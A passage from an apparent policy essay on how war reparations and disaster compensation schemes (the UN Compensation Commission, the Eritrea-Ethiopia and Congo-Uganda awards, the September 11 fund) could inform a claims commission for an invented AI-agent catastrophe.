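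Germany fell behind on deliveries of coal and timber, and in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. The German government printed money to support striking workers there, which turned severe inflation into hyperinflation. The creditors eased the payments in 1924 and again in 1929, when they agreed to a schedule that would have run until 1988. They effectively gave up collecting in 1932, after Germany had paid about 20 billion marks.

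Historians still disagree about whether Germany was unable or unwilling to pay reparations. It had financed the war by borrowing, which started the inflation, and in the later 1920s it borrowed more abroad than it paid in reparations. Either way, the creditors designed the bill badly, because German governments did not want to run a budget surplus that would go to France.

### Iraq's people and Iraq's victims

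The Security Council tried to avoid this mistake in 1991. In Resolution 687, it told the Secretary-General to recommend a ceiling on Iraq's contributions that took into account the needs of its people and economy, its ability to pay and its foreign debts. His figure of 30 percent of oil revenue limited what Iraq paid each year but not the total it owed, which nobody yet knew.

He had assumed that Iraq would be trading normally, but most of the early money came from the oil-for-food programme, while Iraq was still under sanctions and most Iraqis depended on food rations. About $18 billion of the programme's roughly $64 billion in oil sales went to compensation. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the effects of the sanctions. Critics asked why families who had no say in the invasion should go short of medicine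 to compensate foreign companies. Iraq's government shared the blame, because it had delayed and abused the programme. But the critics had a good case for postponing the company awards, and the Security Council partly conceded it in 2000 by cutting the fund's share.

Owen argued in 1998 that the UN should keep making Iraq pay, despite growing pressure from businesses that wanted to trade with it. She cited Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who held that those who cause a war owe restitution for the harm it does. Most Iraqis had not caused the war, but any relief for Iraq meant a longer wait for the migrant workers who had lost their savings in Kuwait and had not caused it either.

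### Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea and Ethiopia, two of the world's poorest countries, fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 and then agreed to let five arbitrators decide their claims against each other. The arbitrators found that both had broken international law. Ethiopia sought about $14.3 billion, more than three times Eritrea's annual national product. Eritrea sought nearly $6 billion.

In the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award* (2009), the arbitrators concluded that sums of this size would place "crippling burdens" on both populations. Ethiopia had argued that the debt would fall on the government, not the people, but the arbitrators disagreed because a government can pay a huge award only with money that its citizens need for health care and schools. Both countries had also joined human rights treaties that forbid depriving a people of its means of subsistence. The arbitrators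 considered capping the awards for this reason, but decided that they did not have to settle whether a cap was required.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's awards were small enough to make a cap unnecessary. Ethiopia won $174 million, and Eritrea won $161.5 million plus $2.1 million for individual claimants, according to Opinio Juris' *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Awards Final Damages* (2009). Ethiopia received about 1 percent of what it had sought, and Eritrea about 3 percent. The arbitrators blamed weak evidence and admitted that the awards probably did not cover all the unlawful damage.

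After the two states' awards were offset, Eritrea owed Ethiopia a net $12.6 million. The Mail & Guardian's *Panel gives Ethiopia, Eritrea damages over war* (2009) reported that Eritrea promised to respect the ruling and Ethiopia objected to the amount. Neither government appears to have announced a payment since.

Ethiopia had earlier suggested turning the commission into a body that would raise relief money from foreign donors for both countries. Eritrea had serious reservations, and the arbitrators thought it was too late for such a change because they had already found both sides liable. The victims would probably have lost nothing if the commission had tried it, because so little money was due to pass between the two countries.

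### Congo v. Uganda

The International Court of Justice faced the same issue when it set compensation for Uganda's military operations in eastern Congo. Congo claimed $11.3 billion and argued that the amount should depend only on the injury. Uganda replied that international law does not allow an award beyond a state's means. In 2022 the Court awarded $325 million, about 3 percent of the claim. Because it found that Uganda had the capacity to pay this amount, the Court did not decide whether poverty can reduce an award, a question the arbitrators in 2009 had also left open.

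The Court awarded "global sums" of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Where the evidence proved serious harm but not its exact extent, the judges used fairness to choose a figure within the range the evidence suggested. They did not explain how they reached the figures or say how much of the $225 million was for deaths. Ventura remarks in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* that a cynic might think the judges had made the numbers up. Judge Yusuf, who voted for the award, criticised it on similar grounds. He also thought the judgment implicitly counted the potential burden on Uganda among its considerations of fairness. If he was right, the Court may have reduced the award because of Uganda's poverty without saying so, and the lack of explanation makes this impossible to check.

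Uganda had to pay $65 million each September from 2022 to 2026, with 6 percent interest on late payments. Its government called the judgment "unfair and wrong" but paid the first instalment (Africanews, *Uganda pays DRC $65m in first installment of war reparations*, 2022). It is less clear whether Uganda has paid the other four in full.

The Court had welcomed Congo's promise that a special fund would distribute the money fairly. Justice Info's *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026) reports accusations of massive embezzlement from that fund. In November, the fund's board was reviewing an audit of a list of 14,800 people in the city of Kisangani who had supposedly received $2,000 each, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026). Taking money from Ugandan taxpayers is hard to justify if it does not reach Congolese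 victims.

### Reducing the debt or spreading it out

The traditional rule is full reparation. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the unlawful act. Early drafts of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility made an exception to protect a people's means of subsistence, but the commission dropped it from the final text. Supporters of the rule conclude that a state's poverty may affect when it pays but not how much it owes.

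The practical argument for paying awards in instalments instead of reducing them is also strong. Victims are often as poor as the people who would have to pay, and most Congolese are poorer than most Ugandans. Instalments can protect schools and hospitals in the paying country without cancelling anyone's award. Iraq is the best example, because it eventually paid the UNCC's awards in full, at rates its later governments could afford.

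Iraq had oil, however, and few poor countries have anything like it. A large unpaid debt can also deter lenders and investors, even when the yearly instalments are small. By the time Iraq finished paying in 2022, more than half its people had been born after the invasion of Kuwait. For a state, it seems best to fix the full amount, limit the yearly payment and let creditors openly forgive the remainder if the state can no longer pay it. That would at least keep any reduction from being hidden in an unexplained lump sum.

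### When the debtor is a company

The human rights argument is much weaker for an AI developer than for a state, because a developer has no population to feed. Its shareholders chose to take a risk in the hope of profit, and most of its engineers could find other work. The argument that excessive demands raise less money is stronger for a developer, because a company can cease to exist.

Shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but owe nothing more. If the claims exceed what the company is worth, it goes bankrupt and its creditors divide the assets. Lenders that hold the company's chips and buildings as security usually collect first, while disaster victims wait with the ordinary creditors. There might be little left for them, because used chips lose value quickly, researchers leave, and a model that has just shut down hospitals in 40 countries would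 not sell for much.

Limited liability also weakens a company's incentive to prevent a disaster. *In the aftermath of the disaster* (Faure, 2016) argues that the threat of having to pay victims can make companies more careful, but that a company can compensate them only if it is solvent. A developer worth $100 billion loses no more in a $160 billion disaster than in one costing $100 billion, so its shareholders gain nothing from preventing the extra $60 billion of harm.

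### One developer and $160 billion

Suppose the developer in the invented case has a constant revenue of $50 billion a year and must pay the whole $160 billion itself. The table shows how long this would take at different rates.

| Invented case: share of revenue | Paid per year | Time without interest | Time with 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 64 years | Never |
| 10% | $5 billion | 32 years | Never |
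| 20% | $10 billion | 16 years | 26 years |
| 30% | $15 billion | 11 years | 14 years |

At the two lower rates, the developer would not cover the first year's interest of $6.4 billion. An AI commission relying on one developer would probably have to forgo interest, as the UNCC did.

An AI developer would struggle to pay 30 percent of its revenue, the ceiling the Security Council set for Iraq's oil exports. Iraq's oil cost only a few dollars a barrel to produce, whereas a developer spends much of its revenue on chips, electricity and staff. If it keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, a 30 percent charge turns a yearly profit of $10 billion into a loss of $5 billion. Competitors that owe nothing could then undercut its prices and hire its best people.

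If the charge ruined the developer after three years, the fund would have received $45 billion. If the developer survived, a 10 percent charge would raise that much in nine years and continue to raise money afterwards. Few people can be confident that any AI company will last nine years, so the commission would have reason to take more in the early years than it would from a state.

BP, a very large oil company, was able to bear the cost of its 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, which came to about $65 billion over many years. That was less than a quarter of its 2010 revenue. The developer in the invented case would owe more than three years' revenue.

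### Caps, parent companies and the state

A liability cap sets the most that a company can owe for one disaster. It makes the risk easier to insure and may keep the company alive to pay, but victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap. Like bankruptcy, a cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. American law capped BP's liability for most economic damage at $75 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The cap would not have applied if BP had been grossly negligent, and BP waived it under heavy political pressure. A smaller company, or one with less to lose in the United States, might have insisted on the cap.

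If governments want to cap AI developers' liability, they should set the cap near the largest sum that a developer and its insurers could pay. The cap should not apply to a developer that hid test results or ignored a known fault. A cap on yearly payments is safer than a cap on the total, because it protects the company without cancelling the rest of the debt.

Some developers belong to much larger groups. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A 5 percent charge on revenue at that level would raise $160 billion in a little over nine years. But courts treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, and usually make the parent pay only if it was at fault or abused the separation. The Bhopal plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide held just over half the shares, and the American parent always denied responsibility for the disaster.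 In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta over its subsidiary's pollution, because the parent had arguably taken enough control to owe them a duty of care.

An AI group could likewise put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. Governments can prevent this by requiring the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's liabilities before the subsidiary can sell its products. This would not work for an independent developer, whose big investors are only shareholders and can lose no more than they invested.

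Finally, a state could keep the developer in business so that it can pay. Japan did this with TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, after the 2011 accident. Japanese law put no limit on TEPCO's liability, and the company could not have met the claims alone. The government set up a public body to advance the money and took control of the company. TEPCO and other nuclear operators repay the advances over time. TEPCO has paid victims more than 10 trillion yen, which is more than the UNCC paid in total.

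Faure warns that compensation financed by governments gives companies less reason to prevent disasters. Japan's approach was less open to this objection than a simple bailout, because TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment. However, electricity customers have borne part of the cost. A government that took over an AI developer could give the compensation fund shares in the developer, as an American court did for asbestos victims when the manufacturer Johns-Manville came out of bankruptcy in 1988. The victims would then own part of the developer and benefit if it recovered, but its quickest way to repay them might be to release its next model before it had finished testing.

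## Who may claim, through whom, and for which losses

When the responsible party cannot pay everyone in full, each extra claim a commission admits leaves less for other claimants. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) limited claims by requiring that the loss be a direct result of Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait and, normally, that a government submit the claim.

### Filing through governments

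In August 1991, the UNCC's Governing Council adopted *Criteria for Expedited Processing of Urgent Claims* (Decision 1), which let governments file for other residents as well as their own citizens. Each claimant signed a statement that the information was correct and that they had not claimed for the same loss twice. The government then confirmed that, as far as it knew, the claimants were its nationals or residents and their information was true.

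The arrangement saved the UNCC a great deal of work, because the commission dealt with about a hundred governments instead of well over a million people and received forms in the UN's official languages rather than in every language claimants spoke. Governments could also check a passport number or find a village far more easily than a new office in Geneva could.

Governments could also charge for this work. The UNCC's *Distribution of Payments and Transparency* (1994) limited the fees to a government's actual costs, up to a maximum of 1.5 or 3 percent of the award. By November 2002, governments and agencies had kept $190 million, or 1.2 percent of the money paid out, according to the UN Board of Auditors (2004). One unnamed government kept $156 million of this. The UNCC concluded that this government's actual costs were even higher, but the auditors could not confirm this and noted that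 the UNCC had never rejected a fee. In the invented case, the same maximum rates would let governments keep $240 million of the $16 billion for individuals and $2.4 billion of the $80 billion for companies.

The rule was hardest on people with a careless or hostile government, because they had no right to file alone if it never collected their forms. The UNCC's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992), known as Decision 7, allowed a company whose home state failed to file to apply to the UNCC itself within three months and receive any award directly. Oddly, the rules gave this protection to companies, which could hire lawyers, but not to labourers.

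### Whether the money arrived

Governments had to tell the UNCC how they planned to distribute awards and then report whom they had paid. By the end of 2003, the UNCC had sent them 2.1 million payments to pass on to claimants. Auditors found that for 30 percent of these payments, the UNCC had only summaries without details of individual claims. Its staff had made eight visits to examine national payment systems, but they did not check on any of these visits, even for a sample, that claimants had received their money.

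The UN's internal auditors suggested in 1998 that governments should supply audit certificates. The Governing Council agreed only in September 2003, after the UNCC had paid out $18 billion, including nearly all the small claims. Certificates would have been most useful for those claims, since a large company can usually make sure it receives its award. Several governments on the Council were distributing awards themselves, which may explain their reluctance.

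The power to stop payments worked better. In October 2002 the UNCC was withholding $38.1 million from governments that had not reported or had not returned undistributed money. Fourteen months later, after most of them had complied, it was withholding $2.7 million.

Governments also returned money to the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) when they could not find the claimant. The UNCC's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities* explains that the commission kept this money in case the claimant was found later, but anyone whom a government located after 30 September 2006 lost the award. The UNCC left $50.2 million unpaid, only about 0.1 percent of all awards, mainly because governments had not located claimants in time. These records contain no sign of large-scale theft by governments, but hardly anyone looked for it, so this is weak reassurance.

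### People without a government

Decision 1 allowed the Governing Council to appoint someone to file claims for people who had no government to file for them. The UNCC's *Guidelines relating to paragraph 19 of the Criteria for Expedited Processing* (1991) identified Palestinians as the largest such group. Others were stateless people still in Kuwait or stranded at its borders. The UNCC did not have the staff to inform them all, hand out forms and pay them, so it turned to organisations with local offices. The UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency and UNRWA (the agency for Palestinian refugees) filed most of these claims.

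Many Palestinians still missed the deadline. The UNCC later accepted late claims from people who had not had a proper chance to file, and panels reported on four groups of small late claims between 2003 and 2005. In a report on the second group, the UNCC (2004) describes how staff first used a computer to check the names against earlier claims and find people who had already filed.

The bedoun, long-standing residents of Kuwait with no nationality, waited even longer. Many had served in Kuwait's army and police. No government or agency filed for them before the deadline of 1 January 1996, which a panel noted "with regret" in the UNCC's *Report and Recommendations of the “D1” Panel of Commissioners* (2005). In 2003, Kuwait asked for permission to file. The Governing Council agreed in 2004, partly on humanitarian grounds, and set a payment of $2,500 for each eligible adult.

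Once the programme started, Kuwaiti officials searched a population database of 176,968 bedoun for people who seemed to qualify, interviewed claimants in person, and sent the data to Geneva every day. They registered 31,868 claims in under four months. The panel took another six months to review the claims and approved all but 153.

The official records were often wrong. Database entries indicated that 387 of the claimants were ineligible, but 304 of them proved their entries mistaken. Another 957 people appeared in neither of Kuwait's two databases, and 949 of them qualified through their own documents. If the UNCC had relied on the databases alone, it would have rejected more than 1,200 eligible people.

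Claimants had to have been resident in Kuwait until January 1996, so a bedoun who had fled the war and never managed to return received nothing. The Council acknowledged that $2,500 might be less than some claimants would have won in the ordinary programme.

Before it opens, an AI commission should appoint a body to file claims for refugees, undocumented migrants, and anyone whose government refuses to file. Some governments may refuse because they have close ties to the developer or approved its product for their hospitals. The UNCC excluded Iraqis who had no other nationality, but a similar rule would make little sense here, because patients in the developer's home country are no more responsible for the failure than patients anywhere else.

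### Egypt's consolidated claim

A government that is willing to claim for its citizens can still file badly. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Egyptians working in Iraq had paid their savings into Iraqi banks, which sent the money to Egypt in dollars. The transfers stopped in August 1990. In December 1993 Egypt filed a single claim for $491 million on behalf of 915,527 workers, under an agreement with the UNCC that made 1.24 million separate forms unnecessary.

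A panel first had to separate losses caused by the invasion from Iraq's older debts, which resolution 687 excluded. A transfer normally took about a month, so the panel accepted only claims for money that workers had deposited on or after 2 July 1990. Earlier deposits should already have reached Egypt by the time the invasion began.

Egypt then had four months to produce the banks' payment orders. It sent them without a list of names, which followed four months later on 42 computer disks, according to the UNCC's *Final Report and Recommendations of the Panel of Commissioners* (1997). The orders came to $84.8 million. Iraq had earlier reported $118 million in orders issued after the invasion, but it did not answer Egypt's two requests to explain that figure. The panel accepted that the real total might well be higher, but it would not pay people whose names and amounts it did not have. It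 awarded $84.4 million for 223,817 transfers, an average of about $377.

The workers might have been able to fill the gap, because Iraqi banks had given them a yellow form for each deposit, but Egypt did not submit even a few samples. In 2012 Iraq finally agreed to pay the frozen transfers. Amwal Al Ghad's *AAIB Disburses 12,000 Yellow Remittances* put the total at $408 million for 670,000 Egyptians, almost exactly what the UNCC had left out. Workers had to bring the original form or a passport, and another Amwal Al Ghad report says one bank processed 49,151 transfers in eight days, so many workers had evidently kept their papers for two decades.

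### Filing online

Ukrainians file their own claims with the Register of Damage through Diia, a government website and app that already holds their identity details, and attach documents and photographs. The Ukrainian state provides the software, but the Register's staff in The Hague decide whether a claim is eligible. With a similar system, an Egyptian worker with a yellow form could have photographed it and sent it in.

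People without a smartphone or a digital identity need help to file online, and those living under Russian occupation may be afraid to apply. Online filing also does not speed up payment. *War compensations for Ukrainians* (Naiduk, 2026) reported in September that people harmed by the war were still waiting for compensation.

An AI commission could let people file online, with governments, charities and local offices helping those who cannot. It would still need paper forms, because the disaster might have disabled the networks. Governments would confirm identities, but a missing record should not end a claim, given what happened with the bedoun. The commission could pay most people directly through a bank or mobile phone account and contact a random sample to confirm that the money had arrived.

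### What counted as a direct loss

Decision 1 listed five circumstances in which the UNCC would treat a loss as a result of the invasion, and Decision 7 applied the same list to larger claims, companies and governments:

- military operations or threats of military action by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991;
- people leaving Iraq or Kuwait, being unable to leave, or deciding not to return;
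- actions by Iraqi officials, employees or agents in connection with the invasion;
- the breakdown of civil order in Iraq or Kuwait;
- hostage-taking and other illegal detention.

The words "by either side" made Iraq responsible for damage done by the armies that fought to expel it. A Kuwaiti family whose house collapsed in a bombing raid did not have to find out whose bomb it was. A shopkeeper could claim for looting without showing that the looters were Iraqi soldiers.

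A UNCC (1999) panel that handled claims by foreign companies required claimants to show that one of these circumstances had directly caused their loss, although some claimants had thought any connection would be enough. They did not have to show that the circumstance itself, such as the missile attacks on Israel, resulted from the invasion of Kuwait. Direct causation was usually easy to show for losses inside Kuwait, but the panel wanted more specific evidence for losses farther away.

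The panel decided which distant places had faced a real threat by asking whether Iraq had specifically threatened the place and whether its missiles could reach it. In a later report on airlines and shipping companies, the UNCC (1999) panel used the answers to draw up a table of places and dates. The table included Israel from 15 January 1991, but Qatar only from 25 February, when a missile struck. It included the northern Persian Gulf because Iraq had laid mines there. It also included Jordan's airspace, because missiles flew through it, but not Jordan's territory.

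The panel's decisions on particular losses give a better idea of the test than the word "direct" does.

| Loss | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli factories closed by government safety orders | Accepted | Foreseeable response to missile attacks |
| Fewer tourists in Israel | Accepted | Foreseeable response to missile attacks |
| Fewer tourists in Morocco and Tunisia | Rejected | General fear, without a specific threat |
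| Extra war-risk insurance in affected areas | Accepted, except for terrorism cover | Insurers' reaction was foreseeable |
| Higher fuel prices worldwide | Rejected | Result of the embargo and market expectations |
| Flights rerouted around the Middle East | Rejected | Extra cost practically impossible to isolate |
| Lost business of an Egyptian shipping company that relied on suppliers in the affected area | Rejected | Loss came through other companies' business |

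Another person's decision generally did not break the chain of causation if it was a reasonable and foreseeable response to the invasion, so Iraq had to pay for losses from Israeli curfews. But if a Kuwaiti customer could have paid a supplier's bill and chose to spend the money on something else, that was an independent decision, and Iraq was not liable for the unpaid bill.

### The embargo and losses with two causes

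The Security Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion. Many companies then lost business for two reasons at once, the war and the embargo. The UNCC's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993), known as Decision 15, set out what the panels should do:

- If the embargo alone caused the loss, the company received nothing.
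- If the invasion alone caused an identifiable part of the loss, the company received compensation for that part.
- If the whole loss was attributable to the invasion as well as to the embargo, the company received full compensation.

Decision 15 gives the example of a ship that turned back from a Kuwaiti port. The embargo would have stopped it from trading, but the port was also too dangerous to enter, so the owner could recover the whole loss.

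The panels often used dates to separate losses caused by the war from losses caused by the embargo. A Jordanian bus company could claim for its lost service to Iraq until 2 March 1991. After that the roads were no longer a war zone, and the panel attributed the continuing loss to the embargo. Yet in the same report, the panel allowed a company with contracts with Iraq's state tourism organisation to claim until 30 June, reasoning that tourism needed time to recover. The panel later explained that transport companies generally adapt quickly, which makes the different dates easier to understand, though they were still hardly precise. The UN's auditors also found that the UNCC had compensated one company for goods that the embargo had kept out of the region and that had never been in danger.

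The Governing Council said it excluded embargo losses because their link to the invasion was not direct enough. That reason is hard to reconcile with the rule on foreseeable responses, because if an Israeli curfew was a foreseeable reaction to Iraqi aggression, so was a UN embargo. The better justification is that the embargo affected companies all over the world, and their claims could have overwhelmed a fund that was already short of money.

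### Applying the test to an AI failure

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's ventilators or deleted a bank's records, the damage would be direct and would easily pass the UNCC's test. A café that could not take card payments because an agent had disabled the payment network would also have a good claim, if it could prove its losses. Its coffee supplier's claim would probably fail, as the Egyptian shipping company's did. That is harsh, but if the commission compensated suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers, it could never close the list of claimants.

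Claims for losses from panic are harder to decide. By analogy with the tourists, a bank should be able to claim if customers withdrew their money because its own systems had failed, but not if they were nervous about banks in general. However, tourists could see from a map that Morocco was far from Iraq, while bank customers seldom know which software their bank runs, so withdrawing money from a healthy bank on the first day might be sensible. The commission could therefore accept losses from panic at any bank in an affected country until the authorities announced which systems were faulty, and only at the affected banks after that.

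The UNCC treated losses from Israeli curfews as compensable but not losses from the embargo, and government orders after an AI catastrophe could resemble either. If a regulator tells every hospital to switch off the agent system tonight, the losses resemble those from a curfew, and the developer should pay for them. If parliament bans the developer's products a year later, companies that relied on them also suffer losses, but the ban is a policy choice more like the embargo. The commission could set a limit, perhaps 30 days, after which it would no longer presume that losses from an order were direct.

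#### Criminals and modified models

Criminals might exploit the disaster, for example by robbing shops whose alarms had failed. The rule about reasonable and foreseeable responses does not fit them well, because robbery may be foreseeable but is not reasonable. The UNCC's rule on the breakdown of civil order is a better model. It covered looting because the invasion had removed people's normal protection. An AI commission could likewise cover crimes made possible by a listed system failure. If a fraudster uses a properly working model to write convincing emails, there has been no such failure, and the victim should go to the ordinary courts.

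Models that anyone can download and change are a harder case still. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a dangerous fault, a software company retrains it, and a hospital installs it without a backup. The UNCC's rule on two causes, in Decision 15, works if the original fault would have done all the damage anyway. But often there would have been no damage unless all three had made a mistake. The rule was not written for that situation, because its test is whether the loss would have happened without the embargo.

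A commission could pay the injured patient in full and divide the bill among the companies afterwards. This is fairer to patients than making them wait, but the fund bears the cost if the software company has no money. The developer should owe nothing if the retraining alone created the fault.

Engineers can test this by experiment, which was impossible with a war. They can run the original and modified models on the same task and compare the results. If both fail in the same way, the original fault is the likely cause. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the engineers would need many runs. They would also need the exact versions and settings in use on the day, which a company that keeps updating its model may no longer have.

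#### Missing logs

The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches of summer 2026 were a mild case of the evidence problem, because the developers disclosed what had happened. Without disclosure, an outside victim would usually have only the records of its own computers. These may show that there was a break-in, but not necessarily which model did it, what instructions it had, or whether a person was directing it.

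After a failure in a finished product, the records would also be scattered. The developer might have the model's output, the software company might have the instructions it gave the model, and the hospital might have a list of what its machines did. Each may delete its records on a different schedule, and each may have a reason to want the others' records lost.

The panel that heard Egypt's claim made Egypt prove facts that only Iraq could check, even though Iraq had ignored requests to explain its own figure. If a company destroys logs after an order to keep them, or refuses to hand them over, an AI commission should instead presume that the logs would have supported the claimants. It should not apply this presumption to records that privacy law required the company to delete, or to records that a small clinic's computer overwrote before anyone knew of the disaster.

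### A list of presumed-direct events

An AI commission could adopt a list like the one in Decision 1, combined with a table of affected systems, places and dates. The technical inquiry would draw up the table and correct it as evidence came in. The commission would then presume that a loss was direct if the claimant showed that it resulted from one of these events:

- A listed AI system, including a copy or modified version with the same fault, failed or took a harmful action during the listed period.
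- A hospital, power grid, payment network or other essential service that depended on a listed system stopped working properly.
- An operator or public authority switched off a listed system in the first 30 days to prevent further harm.
- People evacuated a building, moved patients, restored data or took other reasonable emergency measures.
- Somebody committed a crime that a listed failure had made possible.
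- Customers withdrew money from a bank in an affected country before the authorities had identified the faulty systems.

In the invented case, the inquiry might list Nairobi's electricity supply from 2 p.m. on a Tuesday until the next morning. The family of a patient whose ventilator stopped that evening would have to show that the patient was there and died because the ventilator lost power, but not how the agent caused the blackout. The developer could still try to prove that the hospital's generator had been broken for months, but under the approach described above, that would affect how the companies and the hospital divided the bill, not whether the family received an award.

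The list should exclude general falls in share prices, higher prices for rival products, and sales lost only because of another company's losses. It should still let claimants prove direct losses it doesn't mention, as Decision 15 did for losses outside the five circumstances. Such claims would probably be much more common under an AI list, because its drafters would not have seen the kind of disaster it was meant for, while the UNCC's drafters were familiar with invasions.

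## Fixed sums or individual valuation

Once a commission accepts that a loss was direct, it has to decide how much to pay. It can pay the same sum to everyone who suffered the same type of harm, or work out what each person lost. The UNCC used fixed sums for its simplest claims. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF), the no-fault fund that the US Congress created in 2001, valued each death separately.

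### $2,500 on simple proof

Under Decision 1, the UNCC offered $2,500 to anyone who had left Iraq or Kuwait during the occupation, had suffered a serious injury, or had lost a spouse, child or parent. Claimants needed simple documents to prove the event and, for a death, the family tie, but no evidence of what they had lost. One person could collect for more than one of these events. The rules limited each family to $5,000 for departures and $10,000 for deaths, so a widow with four children received $10,000 instead of $12,500.

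People who had left Iraq or Kuwait could claim a higher fixed sum, $4,000 for an individual or $8,000 for a family, if they agreed to file no other claims. Some took the higher sum and then filed for other losses anyway. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Multi-Category Claims* (1994), the Governing Council let these people keep both claims but cut their departure payments to the lower sum. The extra $1,500 for an individual was probably good value for the UNCC, because each person who kept the bargain saved a panel from valuing another claim.

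For injuries and deaths, the $2,500 was interim relief if the claimant had lost more, and the claimant could also file for the rest in category C or D. Category C covered 21 types of loss, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Category C*. The panels asked for more evidence as the sums rose, and accepted less evidence for claims below about $20,000.

Fixed sums let the UNCC approve claims in bulk. In October 1994 the Governing Council approved 53,845 departure claims at one meeting (United Nations, 1994). But a fixed sum of $2,500 was half a year's income for someone earning $5,000 a year and nine days' income for someone earning $100,000, and for a death it covered little more than a funeral. Like the German foundation's payments to forced labourers, the sum depended on what had happened to people, not on how much they had lost.

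### How the September 11 fund valued a death

The US attorney general appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, to run the September 11 fund. Congress told him to compensate each claimant for lost income and for suffering, and to deduct insurance and similar benefits. Congress set no limit on the total the fund could pay. Claimants gave up the right to sue almost anyone except the terrorists.

Feinberg published tables so that families could estimate their awards before they chose between the fund and the courts. The calculation, which Feinberg, Biros and colleagues set out in *Final Report*, went roughly as follows:

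1. Staff took the victim's average pay, usually from 1998 to 2001, and added benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions.
2. They subtracted taxes, and usually another 3 percent for the risk of unemployment.
3. They projected this income over an average working life, with rises for inflation, productivity and age.
4. They subtracted what the victim would have spent on himself or herself, which was a larger share for single people than for parents.
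5. They converted the future income into its value as a single payment today.
6. They added $250,000 for the victim's suffering, and $100,000 each for a spouse and every dependant.
7. They subtracted life insurance, survivors' pensions and similar benefits, but not gifts from charities.

Suppose a family's loss after the first four steps came to $40,000 a year for 25 years, and that pay rises roughly cancelled out the discount for receiving the money early. The lost income would be worth $1 million. The death itself would add $250,000, and a widow and two children another $300,000. If the victim had $400,000 of life insurance, that would be deducted, and the family would receive $1.15 million.

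Feinberg and his staff made several assumptions in the families' favour. They applied men's figures for working life and pay growth to women too, because men on average worked longer and got larger rises. For children and students, they generally assumed the average American wage. For homemakers, they estimated the cost of hiring someone to do the same work. Women's families still received less on average, about $1.4 million compared with about $2.3 million for men's, presumably in large part because the calculation started from actual pay.

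The tables stopped at an income of $231,000 a year, and 98 percent of Americans earned that much or less. Families of higher earners could ask for more at a hearing, and often got it. A few sued over the rules, but the courts upheld the rules in 2003.

Families particularly disliked the deductions, which averaged $855,000 per death. A widow whose husband had bought life insurance received less than a similar widow whose husband had not. But the deductions saved taxpayers $2.9 billion and narrowed the gap between awards to rich and poor families. They took about 15 percent of the calculated losses for families whose relative had earned under $25,000, compared with roughly 30 percent for most others.

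### The first phase

The fund closed in 2004. Its $7 billion in awards broke down as follows:

| September 11 fund, first phase | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 2,880 | 2,680 |
| Average | $2.08 million | $393,000 |
| Median | $1.68 million | $109,000 |
| Lowest | $250,000 | $500 |
| Highest | $7.1 million | $8.6 million |
| Total | $6.00 billion | $1.05 billion |

The awards for deaths varied much less than the victims' incomes. Families of people who had earned under $25,000 received about $1.1 million on average. Families of the eight victims who had earned $4 million or more received $6.4 million, about six times as much for more than 160 times the income.

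About 97 percent of the bereaved families joined the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. According to *Unconventional Responses to Unique Catastrophes* (Feinberg, 2014), only 94 sued instead, and all of them later settled. Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance, so a lawsuit would have been slow and might have won little. The high participation rate therefore doesn't show that families thought their awards were fair, though few compensation schemes have persuaded so many people not to sue.

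Feinberg also gave families a chance to talk. His office held 3,962 hearings, and he conducted 931 of them himself. Some families brought wedding videos, which had no bearing on the award.

### The fund reopens

The first phase mostly covered people hurt on the day or soon afterwards. Over the following years, thousands of rescue workers and residents who had breathed the dust at the World Trade Center site fell ill, and Congress reopened the fund for them in 2011. Claimants had to show that they had been in the affected area and had an eligible illness, but they did not have to prove that the dust had caused their own cancer.

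This time Congress limited the money, providing a total of $7.375 billion by 2015. It also capped payments for suffering at $250,000 for cancer and $90,000 for other illnesses, and let the fund count no more than $200,000 of annual income. These caps made the awards more like fixed sums, but the money still ran short. In February 2019 the fund announced that it would cut pending awards by 50 percent and later ones by 70 percent. In July Congress removed the limit on the total and extended the filing deadline to October 2090, as the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* records. The fund then paid the difference to people whose awards it had cut.

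By 31 August 2026, the reopened fund had received 112,302 claims and awarded $18.56 billion, more than two and a half times the cost of the first phase, according to the VCF (2026). It had decided 77,302 claims, awarding an average of about $240,000 per claim. About 800 new claims were arriving each month, and people who had filed complete claims in spring 2025 were only then getting decisions, compared with an average wait of six months in the first phase.

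*9/11 death claims pass 10,000 as cancer toll keeps rising* (Castro, 2026) reports that the 9/11 fund had received 10,029 claims for deaths by the end of October, more than three times the number of people killed in the attacks. Not all of these claims will succeed. A commission that values losses individually can promise full awards only if someone will cover the growing bill, as Congress eventually did. The fund in the invented AI case could not make that promise, because it has only a quarter of the money needed for the claims already counted.

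### Feinberg's case for equal payments

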